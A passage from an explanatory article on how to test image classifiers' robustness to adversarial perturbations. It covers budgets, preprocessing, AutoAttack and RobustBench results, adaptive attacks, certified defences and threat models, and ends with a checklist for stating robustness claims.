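Wang and colleagues allow changes of up to 16/255, Li and colleagues 8/255, and RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard 4/255. Results at these different budgets aren't comparable. Testing at several budgets shows how quickly accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, and can also expose masked gradients.

Testers also need to measure the perturbation in the finished image, because even a 100% transfer rate means little if a person can't recognise the image either. In Lindqvist's tests, one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled other networks on 97–100% of images. But on VGG19 and ResNet-50, it had changed pixel values by as much as 144 steps on average and left the pictures mostly blank.

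Some studies test images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it. They also point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, has changed its ResNet weights and that the newer ones are more robust, so the name "ResNet-50" alone doesn't identify the network tested.

The choice of images can also bias the result. Li and colleagues used only photographs that every victim model had labelled correctly, which keeps ordinary errors out of the score. But this also removes difficult photographs, which probably have smaller margins and are easier to attack. Reporting accuracy on all the images before and after the attack keeps the difficult photographs in the test and still separates ordinary errors from those the attack causes.

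The number of images limits how small a difference a test can detect. For a success rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 60 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. Testing two attacks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but a lead of a few points on a small set is still weak evidence.

### Testing the whole system

Many transfer studies feed adversarial images straight into the victim network, skipping the resizing and cropping that normally come first. Li and colleagues measured the effect using I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The victims' average accuracy on the adversarial images was 86.16% without their usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it. Skipping it therefore overstated the victims' vulnerability, but only by 1.6 percentage points, or about an eighth of the attack's successes.

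That effect is small compared with the up to sevenfold loss that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for query attacks, but they shrank their images much more and measured the length of the perturbation instead of accuracy. The effect of preprocessing on attacks has to be measured for each system.

A test of a deployed system should start with an image file and end with the label the system returns. The attack should account for every step in between, using BPDA for steps without a usable gradient and EOT for random ones. If the attack leaves out a preprocessor that the system uses, the result applies only to attackers who don't know about it. Räber and colleagues' JPEG defence, for example, failed almost completely once the attack accounted for JPEG.

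### Standard attack suites and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, gives researchers a common minimum test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The tester doesn't have to tune the settings, and poor tuning is a common reason an attack is too weak.

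Some published defences fail this test almost completely. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 with less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, although all four correctly label at least 89% of unaltered images. An ordinary undefended network has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples because it isn't designed for any particular defence. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found with another attack. The next table shows leading entries with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figures date from April 2026.

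| Data | Network | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
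| CIFAR-100 | The same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it appears to add between 1.0 and 2.1 percentage points of robust accuracy in the three cases. An adaptive attack using APGD with BPDA removed the gain each time and left the modified network less robust than the original. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is therefore too high, and the best figure is now 73.71%. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack might lower that figure too.

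Additional attacks have made much less difference for ordinary adversarial training. RobustBench lists several networks that were tested with both AutoAttack and a further attack that targets many wrong classes in turn. The further attack lowered their accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. AutoAttack seems to come close to the best available attacks on such networks, but it can overestimate robust accuracy by several percentage points when a defence adds an unusual component.

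RobustBench makes a similar distinction. Its maintainers argue that standard attacks can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the leaderboard restricts which defences it accepts. They welcome adaptive tests as a complement to AutoAttack, but point out that such tests take a lot of time and can't be standardised. RobustBench's rules exclude, among others, networks that make random choices or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. Such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

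Those rules leave out many preprocessors, including random resizing. A developer who uses one of these can't rely on AutoAttack's default version and needs an adaptive attack.

### Proving that no attack can succeed

Attacks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy from above. A mathematical proof, or certificate, supplies a limit from below:

proved accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

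The three-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.4, and changing every value by up to 6 can lower the margin by at most 6 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.36. The margin stays above zero, which proves that no perturbation within that limit can flip the label.

In a deep network, a similar method calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take, layer by layer. These ranges usually come out too wide, because the units can't all reach their extreme values at once. The calculation may therefore fail to prove an image is safe even when no adversarial example exists.

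A small five-layer CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained specially for such proofs, has a proved accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. The true value lies between these two figures, which differ by about 40 of the 10,000 test images. Getting this certainty means accepting low accuracy, since the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading network is far more accurate, but its 73.71% accuracy under attack is unproved.

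Randomised smoothing offers another kind of proof, for ℓ2 perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the most common label wins on a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the safe length is about 0.5. In practice, the classifier estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

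A robustness certificate covers only the norm and budget it was computed for. OPS scores 69.4% against randomised smoothing in the 2026 benchmark. This doesn't contradict the smoothing theorem, because a budget of 16/255 on a 224×224 image allows a change with an ℓ2 length of about 24, far beyond a certified length of 0.5.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

Researchers disagree about whether a defence has to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the classifier. In *PubDef* (2023), Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues argue that such an attacker is unrealistic and that attackers will mostly rely on transfer from public models. Their defence, also called PubDef, trains a network on adversarial examples computed on a few public models. They tested it with 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, while the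 best adversarially trained network kept 36%. It labelled 78% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80% for an undefended network.

This is a much better trade-off for a developer who expects only transfer attacks. Adversarial training for the white-box case lowers the ordinary accuracy of ImageNet networks by 8.5 percentage points on average, according to Bunzel's comparison with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Every user gets this lower accuracy, even if nobody attacks the system.

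The opposing view goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. A classifier's weights make a poor key because replacing them after a leak means training a new network, and query attacks work without them. Sitawarin's own earlier work showed that a few dozen queries can also reveal a preprocessor.

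Defences against transfer attacks can also become outdated quickly. In the 2026 benchmark, the 2025 attack OPS fools ViT about six times as often as MI-FGSM does. A defence that withstood the attacks and public models of 2023 needs testing again whenever better ones appear.

Both kinds of test are useful, but their results support different claims. True robustness to white-box attacks guarantees at least the same accuracy against weaker attackers under the same limit on image changes. Accuracy under transfer attacks does not guarantee accuracy against an attacker who can query the system or obtain its weights. A developer may reasonably choose the cheaper defence for a low-risk service, provided that the developer states which attacker the robustness claim covers and measures what happens when that assumption fails.

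### What a robustness claim should state

- **The system:** the exact weights and every preprocessing step.
- **The images:** how many there are, how the tester chose them, and the system's accuracy on them before the attack.
- **The budget:** the norm and the size of the change in the saved file, with results for more than one budget.
- **The attacker:** what the attacker knows about the weights and preprocessors, what the system returns, and how many queries the attacker may make.
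- **The attacks:** their settings and computation per image, any surrogates and how they were trained, and how the attack adapts to the defence.
- **The score:** whether any wrong label counts, which images the rate covers, and whether averages leave out the surrogates.
- **The result:** the share of images that survive every attack, and the proved accuracy if there is one.
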